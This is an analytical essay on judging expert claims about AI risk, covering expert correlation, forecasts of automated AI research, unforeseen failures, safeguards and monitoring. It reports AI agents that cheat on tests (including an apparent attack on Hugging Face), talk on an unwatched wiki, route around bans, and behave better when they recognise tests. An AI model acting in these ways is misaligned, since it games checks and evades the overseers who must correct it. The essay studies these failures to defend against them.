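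Outside reviewers with limited access can show that a published argument is incomplete, but not whether unpublished work completes it. Six people reviewed DeepMind's safety case for about a day a week over three months. They found gaps in the reasoning, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to release the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

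### How a hundred experts can count as three

When many experts agree, a novice will naturally count heads. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory why this can mislead. Let *H* be a hypothesis, for instance that a certain model is dangerous. Let *X* mean that one expert believes *H*, and *Y* that another does. The combined strength of their agreement is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

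The first fraction measures how much more likely the first expert is to believe *H* if it is true than if it is false. The second fraction measures the same for the second expert, given what the first believes. If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when *H* is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence about *H*.

Suppose a novice initially gives *H* a 10% chance. The first expert calls 80% of dangerous models dangerous, and 20% of harmless ones, so the first fraction is 4 and the novice's estimate rises to about 31%. A second, equally good expert would raise it to 64% by investigating independently, but would leave it at 31% by repeating the first expert's opinion. Most real experts fall in between. If the second reads the first's report critically, and endorses it 90% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is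 wrong, the endorsement raises the estimate from 31% to 40%.

With many experts, it is easier to work with the errors in their estimates. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *r* (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The error of the average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

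With *m* fully independent experts it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.

| Number of experts | Effective number if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.1 | If *r* = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

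The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, so after the first few dozen, more experts of the same sort add almost nothing. Ten people with a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than a thousand with a correlation of 0.3. A novice who wants to learn more should look for an expert who would make different mistakes, such as the pharmacist.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to think AI experts' errors are correlated. Interviewees told Field et al. that colleagues with similar affiliations tend to think alike. Experts also use the same data. Much of the recent evidence about how far AI has taken over AI research comes from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about themselves, so an error in those figures would mislead everyone who relies on them.

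The way researchers find experts can add to the problem. In the same interviews, 20 of the 25 experts named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The team had invited 182 people, of whom 25 agreed to take part. It found some of them through their publications on AI systems that improve themselves, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The team deliberately looked for people who disagreed and makes no claim about what AI researchers in general believe, so the study doesn't support the claim that 80% of AI researchers hold this view.

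### Why track records say so little

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because she can check some expert claims later. For example, hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that he knows something she doesn't, even if she never learns how he makes them.

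Some forecasts about AI can be checked against events, as the prediction of an eclipse can. According to Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance to AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, which fits Pachocki's first prediction well. But Pachocki leads the research meant to make the prediction come true, and his own company measured the result. His prediction also concerns what AI can do, not whether people can recognise when it is dangerous. Clark's forecast is still open, and a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 60% was the right probability.

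Experts' track records may never show in time whose forecasts of catastrophe are more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. The first estimate implies a 90.4% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.9% chance. Ten such years would therefore favour the second estimate by a factor of only about 1.1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 100. A catastrophe would strongly favour the first estimate, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

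Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts in general have much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. This goes too far as a general claim, since fire officers and neonatal nurses do learn from experience. It is more plausible for AI risk, where nobody has the stable cues and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary.

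Experts could build a more useful record by writing down, before each experiment, what they think a model will do and how dangerous that would be. They would get results within weeks instead of decades. A novice could then compare AI developers, security investigators and forecasters on the same cases, and see which of them can recognise danger and which can only predict what a model is able to do.

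### The dispute of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, more than 20 researchers published a warning about AI systems that improve AI. They include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that such systems could compress years of progress into months or less. They report that Anthropic's systems did 26% of the company's internal AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Because companies can copy AI systems, full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced models.

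The argument depends on whether more research effort keeps producing results. In a simplified model, each extra doubling of research effort leads to *k* doublings of the AI workforce, which then does the next round of research. If *k* is 1.2, the rounds bring 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 doublings, and progress speeds up. If *k* is 0.7, they bring 1, 0.7 and 0.49, and the total stays below 3.4 doublings however long the process continues.

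董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article, that the paper's central estimates for a similar quantity are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and such returns continued, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates come from research done by people, and the projection assumes that they would still hold for a vastly larger workforce of machines.

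Sceptics doubt that assumption. Toner and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up, to describe one sceptical model. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes at most 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is ten times as fast if *p* is 90%, but only 1.35 times if *p* is Anthropic's 26%, assuming that shares of work correspond to shares of time. In another sceptical model, people keep discovering that progress requires a new kind of work that AI can't yet do.

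Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said that judging research ideas might be hard to automate. They expected AI systems to generate ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad, which even people with decades of experience do poorly. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly dismissed the possibility that AI systems could improve themselves by automating research, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth.

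The two sides disagree less than a reader of the headlines might think. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper lists hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as factors that could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The article also notes that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity. Their interests are mixed. A prediction that AI will soon transform everything may attract investors, but the paper also calls for auditors inside the companies, compulsory reporting and possibly a speed limit on progress, all of which would constrain their employers.

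Experts disagree about how closely people will remain involved in AI research, and the answer greatly affects whether people can recognise danger. If they remain closely involved, they will keep seeing the results at a pace they can follow. Chan and colleagues think people may have little or no oversight of automated research. Toner and colleagues add that research could accelerate greatly inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to act outside it.

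### Evidence or assumptions

New data can settle some of this dispute. Toner and colleagues would like to know, for example, whether AI systems need less data to learn new tasks as AI takes over more of AI research. If they still need a lot, systems that are excellent at AI research may take a long time to become dangerous in other areas, giving governments time to react. Other questions are harder to settle with current data, such as whether progress will run into an obstacle that nobody has reached yet. One side takes the lack of an obstacle so far as a sign that there is none, while the other thinks it just hasn't appeared yet.

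People who interpret evidence the same way can still disagree widely if they start from different assumptions. Suppose one person gives a dangerous outcome a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. They then see a result that they agree is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first moves to 91% and the second to 9%, so the gap between them grows from 49 to 82 percentage points. After two more independent results of the same strength, they would be at 99.9% and 91%. Shared evidence can therefore bring people closer together eventually, but they may have to decide before they have enough of it.

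In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, used an adversarial collaboration to study why people disagree about AI risk. In this method, opponents work together to identify the sources of their disagreement. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 22 participants, some generalist forecasters and some experts in the field, who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity in the next century. The project followed a 2022 tournament that found large disagreements between such groups.

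80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Part of the dispute is therefore about timing. Small risks also accumulate, so a constant risk of 1% per century comes to about 9.6% over ten centuries. These sceptics can consistently think that people should learn to recognise dangerous AI behaviour and that they have plenty of time to do so. New evidence about the speed of progress could change their minds about the timing, but it would do less to persuade someone who thinks AI systems will never have dangerous aims.

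### Consensus, division and silence

When experts agree, a non-expert should find out exactly what they agree on. DeepMind's safety case claimed that a model would need at least basic awareness of its own situation to do severe harm, and labelled this claim "expert consensus". Outside reviewers found that the two sources it cited supported at most the weaker claim that such awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

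Agreement among experts is most informative when they would be expected to make different mistakes. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible and that people should prepare for it now. In the International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio and colleagues conclude that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically. A non-expert can reasonably infer from this that nobody has a decisive argument against either side, but not how likely each outcome is, let alone whether a particular AI agent is safe.

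When experts are divided, she should weight each group's estimate by how much she trusts that group, rather than assume the chance is 50% or pick the answer she likes. Suppose one group puts the risk of some disaster at 10% and another at 0.1%. If she trusts both equally, her own estimate should be about 5%. Even if she gives the worried group only a tenth of the weight, her estimate is still about 1.1%, which may be enough to justify precautions. This method gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest number, so she first needs Goldman's kinds of evidence to justify the weight she gives the worried group. A division between people who have seen a company's records and people who haven't may disappear once the company publishes those records.

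An expert's silence is easy to misread. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the September paper. His absence alone doesn't show whether he rejects its argument, had no time or wasn't invited.

A lack of expert warnings about a system is reassuring only if somebody would probably have noticed a danger and reported it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system is behaving dangerously. If experts have examined all its records and would recognise and report 80% of dangers, the lack of warnings reduces that chance to about 0.2%. If there is only a 5% chance that they have looked in the right place, the lack of warnings reduces it only to about 0.96%. Similarly, the long period without warnings about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki was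 almost no evidence that they were behaving well, because for most of that time the researchers who later gave the warning had not yet started looking.

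## Failures that nobody anticipated

Experts can't warn about a danger none of them has thought of. People often go further and claim that the most dangerous AI failures will be the ones nobody anticipated. The evidence supports some meanings of that claim much better than others.

### Four ways to be surprised

Before the engineer's company puts its agent to work, a security team lists what might go wrong and designs a safeguard for each entry. A failure is unanticipated if it belongs to a kind that was on nobody's list at that point. Three other sorts of failure can be just as much of a shock:

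- The team lists "agent sends customer data outside the company" and gives it one chance in 100,000, but it happens in the first month. The team had judged it unlikely.
- The team lists "agent uses a password nobody gave it", but no one switches on the check. The team foresaw the failure and ignored it.
- The team lists "agents exchange messages through a channel we don't watch" and starts watching email and chat. The agents leave messages in the names of empty folders. The team foresaw the kind of failure but not the detail.

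Suppose the agent speeds up the nightly report by running part of it on the computer that controls the building's fire alarms, and the alarms become too slow to be useful. Nothing on the list resembles this. A broader entry, such as "agent uses a machine it shouldn't", would arguably have covered it, but an entry as broad as "something goes wrong" would cover every failure. A reasonable test of whether an entry anticipated a failure is whether a safeguard designed for that entry would have had some chance of stopping the failure. "Something goes wrong" doesn't pass, because nobody can design a safeguard against it.

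Better estimates would have helped with the customer data, and more discipline with the password. Neither would have helped with the fire alarms.

### Giving a number to the unknown

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, study decisions by people who don't know all the relevant possibilities. They call a person aware of a possibility if she could take it into account there and then, without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Unawareness therefore includes plain forgetfulness as well as the lack of a concept. Early industrialists could not consider a global greenhouse effect because they had no such idea. A conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus knows what a pest is, but it may not occur to her that the moth could become one. (When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus as they had hoped, so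 an overlooked danger doesn't always come about.)

In standard decision theory, a person lists the ways the world might be and divides a total probability of 1 among them. She gives no probability, not even a low one, to a possibility she hasn't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two ways her list can later grow. In expansion, she adds a possibility that excludes the ones she had, as when a tenant wondering whether her rent will rise realises that her landlord could sell the flat. In refinement, the possibilities she already had split into finer ones, as when the tenant then realises that interest rates could change. Roughly speaking, the folder names are a refinement of an entry that the security team already had, and the fire alarms are an expansion of the list.

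Steele and Stefánsson argue that someone listing the possible outcomes of a decision can sensibly include a vague entry for things she suspects she has left out, and give it a rough probability and value. They reject an entry for every possibility she is unaware of, because she would have to grasp the full set of possibilities to know what the entry stood for. They illustrate the vague entry with solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policy-maker might prefer to do it under every outcome she can name, but still decide against it because she fears outcomes she hasn't thought of.

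Suppose the security team considers giving the agent administrator access to every system. On average, the outcomes on its list would save 10 hours of work. The team also sees a 2% chance that something not on the list will go badly wrong and cost 1,000 hours. The expected result is

$$0.98 \times 10 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = -10.2 \text{ hours}$$

so the team should refuse, even though the known outcomes favour saying yes. The answer changes if the chance is below about 1%, so a good deal depends on where the team gets its 2%. Surprises can also be good. Steele and Stefánsson mention people who go to a film festival partly in the hope of finding a kind of film they had never heard of.

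### What the safeguards leave over

The simplest reading of the claim about unanticipated failures is that safeguards remove the failures people foresaw, so most of those that remain are ones they didn't. For example, if there are 20 possible failures, each with a 5% chance of happening this year, and the team foresaw 16 of them and built safeguards that stop each one 95% of the time, then most of the remaining risk comes from the other four.

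| | Number | Expected failures without safeguards | Expected failures with safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseen | 16 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Unforeseen | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The four unforeseen failures now make up 0.20/0.24, or 83%, of the expected number of failures, up from 20%. Their share is high because the safeguards work, and the team has done well to cut the total by about three quarters. If the safeguards stopped only half of the foreseen failures, the unforeseen ones would make up a third of the total. They are in the majority only if the safeguards stop more than 75% of the foreseen failures.

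The example also makes all the failures equally likely, which favours the claim because people tend to think of common failures first. If each of the four unforeseen failures had a chance of only 0.5%, together they would again make up a third of the total.

Both conditions matter for AI agents today. A company that doesn't run its safeguards, as when OpenAI didn't run its review system during the Hugging Face attack, will mostly suffer failures that somebody foresaw. So this reading should become more accurate as companies get better at handling known dangers.

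### What a search finds

Another reading concerns systems that look for ways to reach a goal. They may find ways their designers never considered. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who gives an AI system a goal *U* because she thinks the best way to achieve it also serves what she really cares about, *V*. She considers a set of options Π_N, while the system searches a larger set Π_M:

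$$\pi_1 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \qquad \pi_0 = \underset{\pi \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

She expects the system to choose π₁, the option in her own set that achieves the most *U*. Instead, it chooses π₀, which achieves more *U* but far less *V*.

Arbital gives the example of a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI system should try to get better and better at compressing its sensory data. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky replied that the system would do better at this goal by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Data that had looked random would suddenly become very easy to compress, and the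 system could repeat this forever. Arbital suggests that people miss such options because they look for normal options that they would like.

The more options an agent searches, the more likely it also is to choose one that nobody anticipated. Suppose the security team thinks of 50 ways to speed up the report and the agent considers 5,000, including those 50. If the team's 50 were a random sample, there would be only a 1% chance that they included the option with the best score. Real lists are more likely to include it because people think of obvious good options early, but less likely to the extent that people don't think of options they would dislike. An option that nobody listed can also be harmless or excellent, like AlphaGo's move 37, so the third condition in Arbital's definition, that π₀ is bad by the programmer's standards, needs separate support.

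Designers can ban a bad option once they discover it, but the system may then turn to a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a hypothetical system that plans to give people heroin because its goal is human happiness. Its programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on any list. They ban all drugs that the system administers, so it considers paying people to administer them. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the banned option probably scored very well, and very similar options will often score well too.

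According to Arbital, a system is likely to keep finding ways around bans if it still searches for the same thing after each one, there are too many similar options to list, and its designers can't state exactly what they want. Chess doesn't meet the last condition because programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need to keep adding bans.

An early real example comes from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that helped design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules made each fleet keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. One of Eurisko's heuristics suggested using warships as the tenders, which worked well enough to prompt a change in the rules.

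In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano agreed with much of this but thought it counted mainly against one way of building AI, in which someone tells a system to maximise a formula and bans a few solutions. He said this design "looks totally doomed" and expected reasonable people to build something else. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to search for a maximum once someone worked out the details.

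Later events give Yudkowsky some support. OpenAI's agents searched for ways to score well, and they replaced their message board within days of losing it. KataGo's attacker found a variant of its ring after the developers had trained against the original. These cases are good evidence that a searching system often finds a similar route when one is blocked. They are weaker evidence that nobody could have imagined the next route, since a second message board is easy to expect after the first.

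### Whether surprises do more harm

One good reason to believe that unforeseen failures do more damage than foreseen ones is that nobody has prepared for them. For example, a team might recognise a foreseen failure after one hour because it has an alarm for it, but take six hours to recognise an unforeseen one. If harm doubles every hour, the unforeseen failure will have done 32 times as much harm by the time the team recognises it.

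The failures that nobody anticipates may be fairly mild, because people who list dangers usually try hardest to think of the worst ones. For example, nobody would expect an agent to start writing its reports in rhyme, but this would do no harm. Security teams already know that an agent might delete the backups, which would do great damage.

The 83% figure counts failures, not harm, so it can't show whether surprises are worse in themselves. Suppose each of the 16 foreseen failures would cause a loss of 1,000 hours, and each of the 4 unforeseen ones a loss of 10 hours. The expected loss is 40 hours from foreseen failures (0.04 × 1,000) and 2 hours from unforeseen ones (0.20 × 10). Unforeseen failures would make up 83% of the expected failures but only about 5% of the expected harm. If the losses were reversed, unforeseen failures would cause nearly all the harm. Nobody has good data on which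 case is closer to the truth for AI systems, so the claim that surprises are worse in themselves remains plausible but unproven.

### What a clean test record shows

The team can test the agent without knowing what to look for and see how often anything goes wrong. If the chance of failure in each run is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

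$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, the same limit that applied to an observer's miss rate. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 failures a night for a company with 10,000 nightly runs. The rule applies to any kind of failure, even one the team has never imagined, provided somebody would notice it.

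The Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the approximate chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once, *N*₁, divided by the total number of failures recorded, *n*. If a team has recorded 200 failures, and 12 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, remove one of the 200 faults and ask whether its kind appears among the other 199. It is missing only if the removed fault was the sole example, which is true of 12 faults out of 200. In symbols, if *pᵢ* is the chance that a fault is of kind *i*, then

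$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is exactly the probability that the *n*th fault is of a kind that hasn't occurred before.

The team can use this as a starting point for the entry in its list that covers whatever it left out. If the 200 faults came from 100,000 runs, a new kind of fault should turn up in about 0.012% of runs, or roughly once a night at first. Most of these faults will be trivial, but the estimate can't show how many won't be. It also depends on how finely the team sorts its faults. If the team treats every fault as unique, it will expect every future fault to be of a new kind, and if it files them all under "agent made a mistake", it will expect no new kinds at all. The team can apply the earlier test here and count two faults as one kind if the same safeguard would have stopped both.

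Both methods assume that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Suppose a share *d* of the situations in real use never came up in testing, while the others come up in the same proportions as before. The agent might fail in every one of the new situations, so the most the team can claim is

$$\text{failure rate in use} \;\le\; (1-d)\,\frac{3}{n} + d$$

With 30,000 clean tests and *d* = 1%, the limit is about 1.01%, roughly a hundred times what the rule of three alone would give. Ten times as many tests of the same sort would lower it only to about 1.001%. The Good-Turing estimate fails in the same way. If every kind of fault found in testing came up several times, the estimated chance that the next fault will be of a new kind is zero, even if real use includes situations of a kind the tests left out.

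A system can behave differently after release than in testing because it recognises the test, because customers ask for things the testers didn't, or because it has more options. According to Arbital, a system may have only some of its later options during development. If a harmful option is missing, the system can behave well in every test and still choose that option after release. The underlying reason, according to *Development phase unpredictable* (Yudkowsky, 2015), is that designers can't search a complicated space of solutions as widely as an advanced system can.

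### Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo nuclear test is a well-known case of experts missing something. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8, but the actual yield was 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* states that the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Some islanders had to wait three days for evacuation.

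The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The bomb was the first American one to use lithium deuteride, a solid fuel. About 40% of the fuel's lithium was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a very good fusion fuel. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert, but fast neutrons can make it produce tritium too. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise attributes the miscalculation to scientists not realising how much the new fuel would contribute.

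The designers knew very little about the lithium-7 reaction. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that one of the first journal papers to estimate the reaction's likelihood appeared on the day of the test. Its figure was about seven times too low, partly because it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, researchers at Los Alamos had a value close to the modern one, mostly from measurements that already existed. Bates and Chadwick add that physicists should have expected lithium-7 to produce tritium, given what they knew by 1954.

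But the missed lithium-7 reaction probably didn't cause the large explosion. Bates and Chadwick's laboratory, Los Alamos, recalculated the test with modern programs and found that lithium-7 didn't contribute very significantly to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the details of the miscalculation were still classified when the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* appeared. Still, the two laboratories agree, and neither had an obvious reason to give up a simple explanation without a confirmed replacement.

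If they are right, Castle Bravo is a poor example of a failure nobody had imagined. The designers knew the bomb might be stronger than their best guess and even gave a maximum. They had foreseen the kind of failure but badly underestimated its size. People still described it for decades as the result of an unknown reaction, so other famous stories of unforeseeable disasters may be worth rechecking.

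The designers could also have protected people better without knowing what was wrong with their calculation. If they had planned for twice their estimated maximum, or 16 megatons, they would have covered the actual yield, which was slightly lower. This would have required a larger evacuation, and it would not have removed every danger, since fallout also depends on the wind.

### Behaviour that people had described years before

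Earlier warnings also make the AI incidents of 2026 less surprising. In one, OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. By 2015 Yudkowsky was writing about systems that meet the literal terms of a goal in a way their designers didn't intend, and Arbital lists unforeseen maxima among the foreseeable difficulties of AI. Researchers had also warned for years about systems that escape their test environment or mislead their overseers.

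The people who wrote about these dangers had anticipated most of what happened in 2026, if a failure counts as anticipated when a safeguard against a danger they described could have stopped it. This is a strong objection to the view that dangerous AI failures are mostly ones nobody imagined. Nobody seems to have predicted that agents would hold discussions on a dormant German wiki, but to prevent it, a company only needed to take seriously the general idea that agents might communicate where no one was watching, and then restrict and monitor their network access. The companies had either not acted on the warnings or not acted on them well enough.

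The objection has two limits. First, people recognise a failure more easily if they already have a name for it, so a list of known incidents will over-represent familiar kinds of failure and probably omit harmful behaviour that fits no existing category. Second, some findings have surprised the people who made them. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations.

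### Whether anything could refute the claim

A critic may reply that nobody could prove the claim wrong. After a failure, supporters of the claim can point to some detail that no one predicted, and if nothing happens, they can say that an unexpected failure is still to come. The criticism is fair if the claim is only that there are failures nobody has thought of, because a new failure can confirm that but no amount of time without failures can refute it.

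The more specific versions of the claim can be tested if researchers first publish a dated list of the failures they expect, with the safeguard each entry suggests. Independent judges could then decide which later incidents the list covers. If safeguards leave mostly unforeseen failures, most incidents at companies with good safeguards should be unlisted. If wider searches turn up more surprises, more capable systems should have a larger share of unlisted incidents than less capable systems given the same tasks. If surprises are worse in themselves, unlisted failures should do more harm on average than listed ones in systems with similar access.

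A team can test its estimate of how often it will be surprised. The team that estimated a 6% chance of a new kind of fault can check its next 100 faults. If the estimate is right, the chance that none is of a new kind is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. So if no new kind appears, the team has good reason to think its estimate was too high.

### Safeguards that need no list

A company doesn't have to know what will go wrong to limit the damage. In the example with 20 failures, improving the safeguards for foreseen dangers can never bring the expected number of failures below 0.20. A crude measure that stops half of all failures, whatever their kind, does better:

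| What the team changes | Expected failures |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.24 |
| The 16 safeguards stop 99% instead of 95% | 0.21 |
| The team thinks of one more failure and adds a safeguard | 0.19 |
| A general measure halves every failure that remains | 0.12 |

The general measure works better than thinking of two more failures (0.145), but not three (0.0975). In practice, though, few measures work equally well against all failures, and each of the main candidates has gaps.

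Margins help when the danger depends on an amount. A company can limit an agent to 20 emails an hour, so that an unforeseen fault can't make it send 20,000 overnight. But a single email can contain the whole customer database, so a margin helps only if it limits the quantity that the danger depends on.

**Limits on access** are broader. Arbital recommends that designers list what a system may do instead of what it may not. An agent that can reach only three named servers can't slow down the fire alarms, even if nobody anticipated that danger. However, it also can't use any good method that its owners didn't think of. The limit can also fail, because the agent may find an unforeseen use for something it is allowed to access, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a software store into a message board. Arbital therefore also suggests giving a system small, well-defined tasks and not having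 it push for the highest possible score, but warns that neither is enough alone.

Being able to undo an AI agent's actions can protect a company even when its other safeguards have failed. If the company can restore every file to yesterday's state, it doesn't matter much why the agent damaged them. But restoring files can't make a leaked secret private again, and the company has to notice the damage before the good copies are gone. If it keeps backups for 30 days and takes six weeks to discover a fault, every copy may contain the damage. The backups also have to be somewhere the agent can't reach.

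**Searching for anomalies** means looking for whatever is unusual instead of whatever is on a list of dangers. A simple method estimates how often an event *x* occurs in normal runs, *p*(*x*), and flags events with a high score on

$$\text{surprise}(x) = -\log_2 p(x)$$

An event that occurs once in a thousand runs scores about 10, and one that occurs once in a million scores about 20. A monitor that uses this score could flag the first report that ran on the fire-alarm computer, but only if the log records which computer each job uses. If the agent had used that computer from its first day, the monitor would treat this as normal and miss the problem. After the company installs a new version of the agent, harmless changes in its behaviour may set off the monitor repeatedly. The score measures only how rare an event is, so the engineer still has to find out whether it is dangerous.

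## Whether reliable warning requires understanding

A limit of 20 emails an hour works equally well whether or not anyone understands the agent it restricts. A company that can contain its agents without understanding them might also be able to recognise danger that way, provided its past warnings have been accurate enough. Doctors often rely on warning signs without knowing why those signs predict illness.

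### Aspirin, thalidomide and other people

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They trusted it because it had worked for many patients. Philosophers of science call a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. Reliabilism is the view that this person can still be justified in trusting the result if the process is in fact reliable. Computational reliabilism applies this view to computer programs. It bases trust on factors such as how well a program's results match measurements and how well the program has worked before.

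Insisting on an explanation can do harm. Suppose a hospital can buy one of two programs that look for tumours in scans, with equal false alarm rates. One finds 85 tumours in 100 and explains its results, while the other finds 95 and explains nothing. A hospital that buys the first will miss ten more tumours in every hundred. The explanation may also be wrong, as was the theory that led doctors to bleed their patients for centuries.

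People can also recognise a danger without knowing its mechanism. In 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the sedative thalidomide to severe malformations in newborn babies. They were able to call for the drug's withdrawal without knowing how it caused the malformations. But by then it had been on sale for about four years and had harmed thousands of children.

Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, make a similar case from everyday life in an article for Warwick Business School. We can't inspect a colleague's neurons, and neither can the colleague. People often explain their choices with plausible stories that they unknowingly made up afterwards. We manage by questioning one another and noticing contradictions. Chater and Myers suggest doing the same with AI systems continually, not only before release. A user could change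 one assumption and see whether the answer changes as it should, or compare today's answer with yesterday's. They acknowledge that a system could pass all such checks and still be deceiving its user.

### What a good record depends on

A record of past results is good evidence about the next case under three conditions:

- The process stays the same from case to case.
- People find out how many of the cases ended.
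- Whatever they are testing doesn't mislead them.

Aspirin meets all three. An AI model is in one respect even more stable than a colleague, because a company can run exact copies of it. But companies often replace models and give them new tools and kinds of work. A hundred thousand good database reports give the engineer's company little evidence of what its agent will do with the payment system.

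A theory is most useful for cases like this, which nobody has observed yet. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares AI research without theories to structural engineering without models of wind shear. An engineer with such a model can calculate what a storm would do to a tower before one hits it.

Companies see the outcomes of many ordinary faults, but they have no record of catastrophes to learn from and can't safely create one. Many outcomes also stay hidden. Doctors can later use a biopsy to check whether a scan showed a tumour, but there may be no comparable way to check an agent's log that looked harmless.

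The last condition fails if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 real opportunities. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 tests without misbehaving (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its failure rate in tests falls to 1 in 1,000 and its chance of a clean record rises to about 37%, so a clean record is only weak evidence that it behaves well outside tests.

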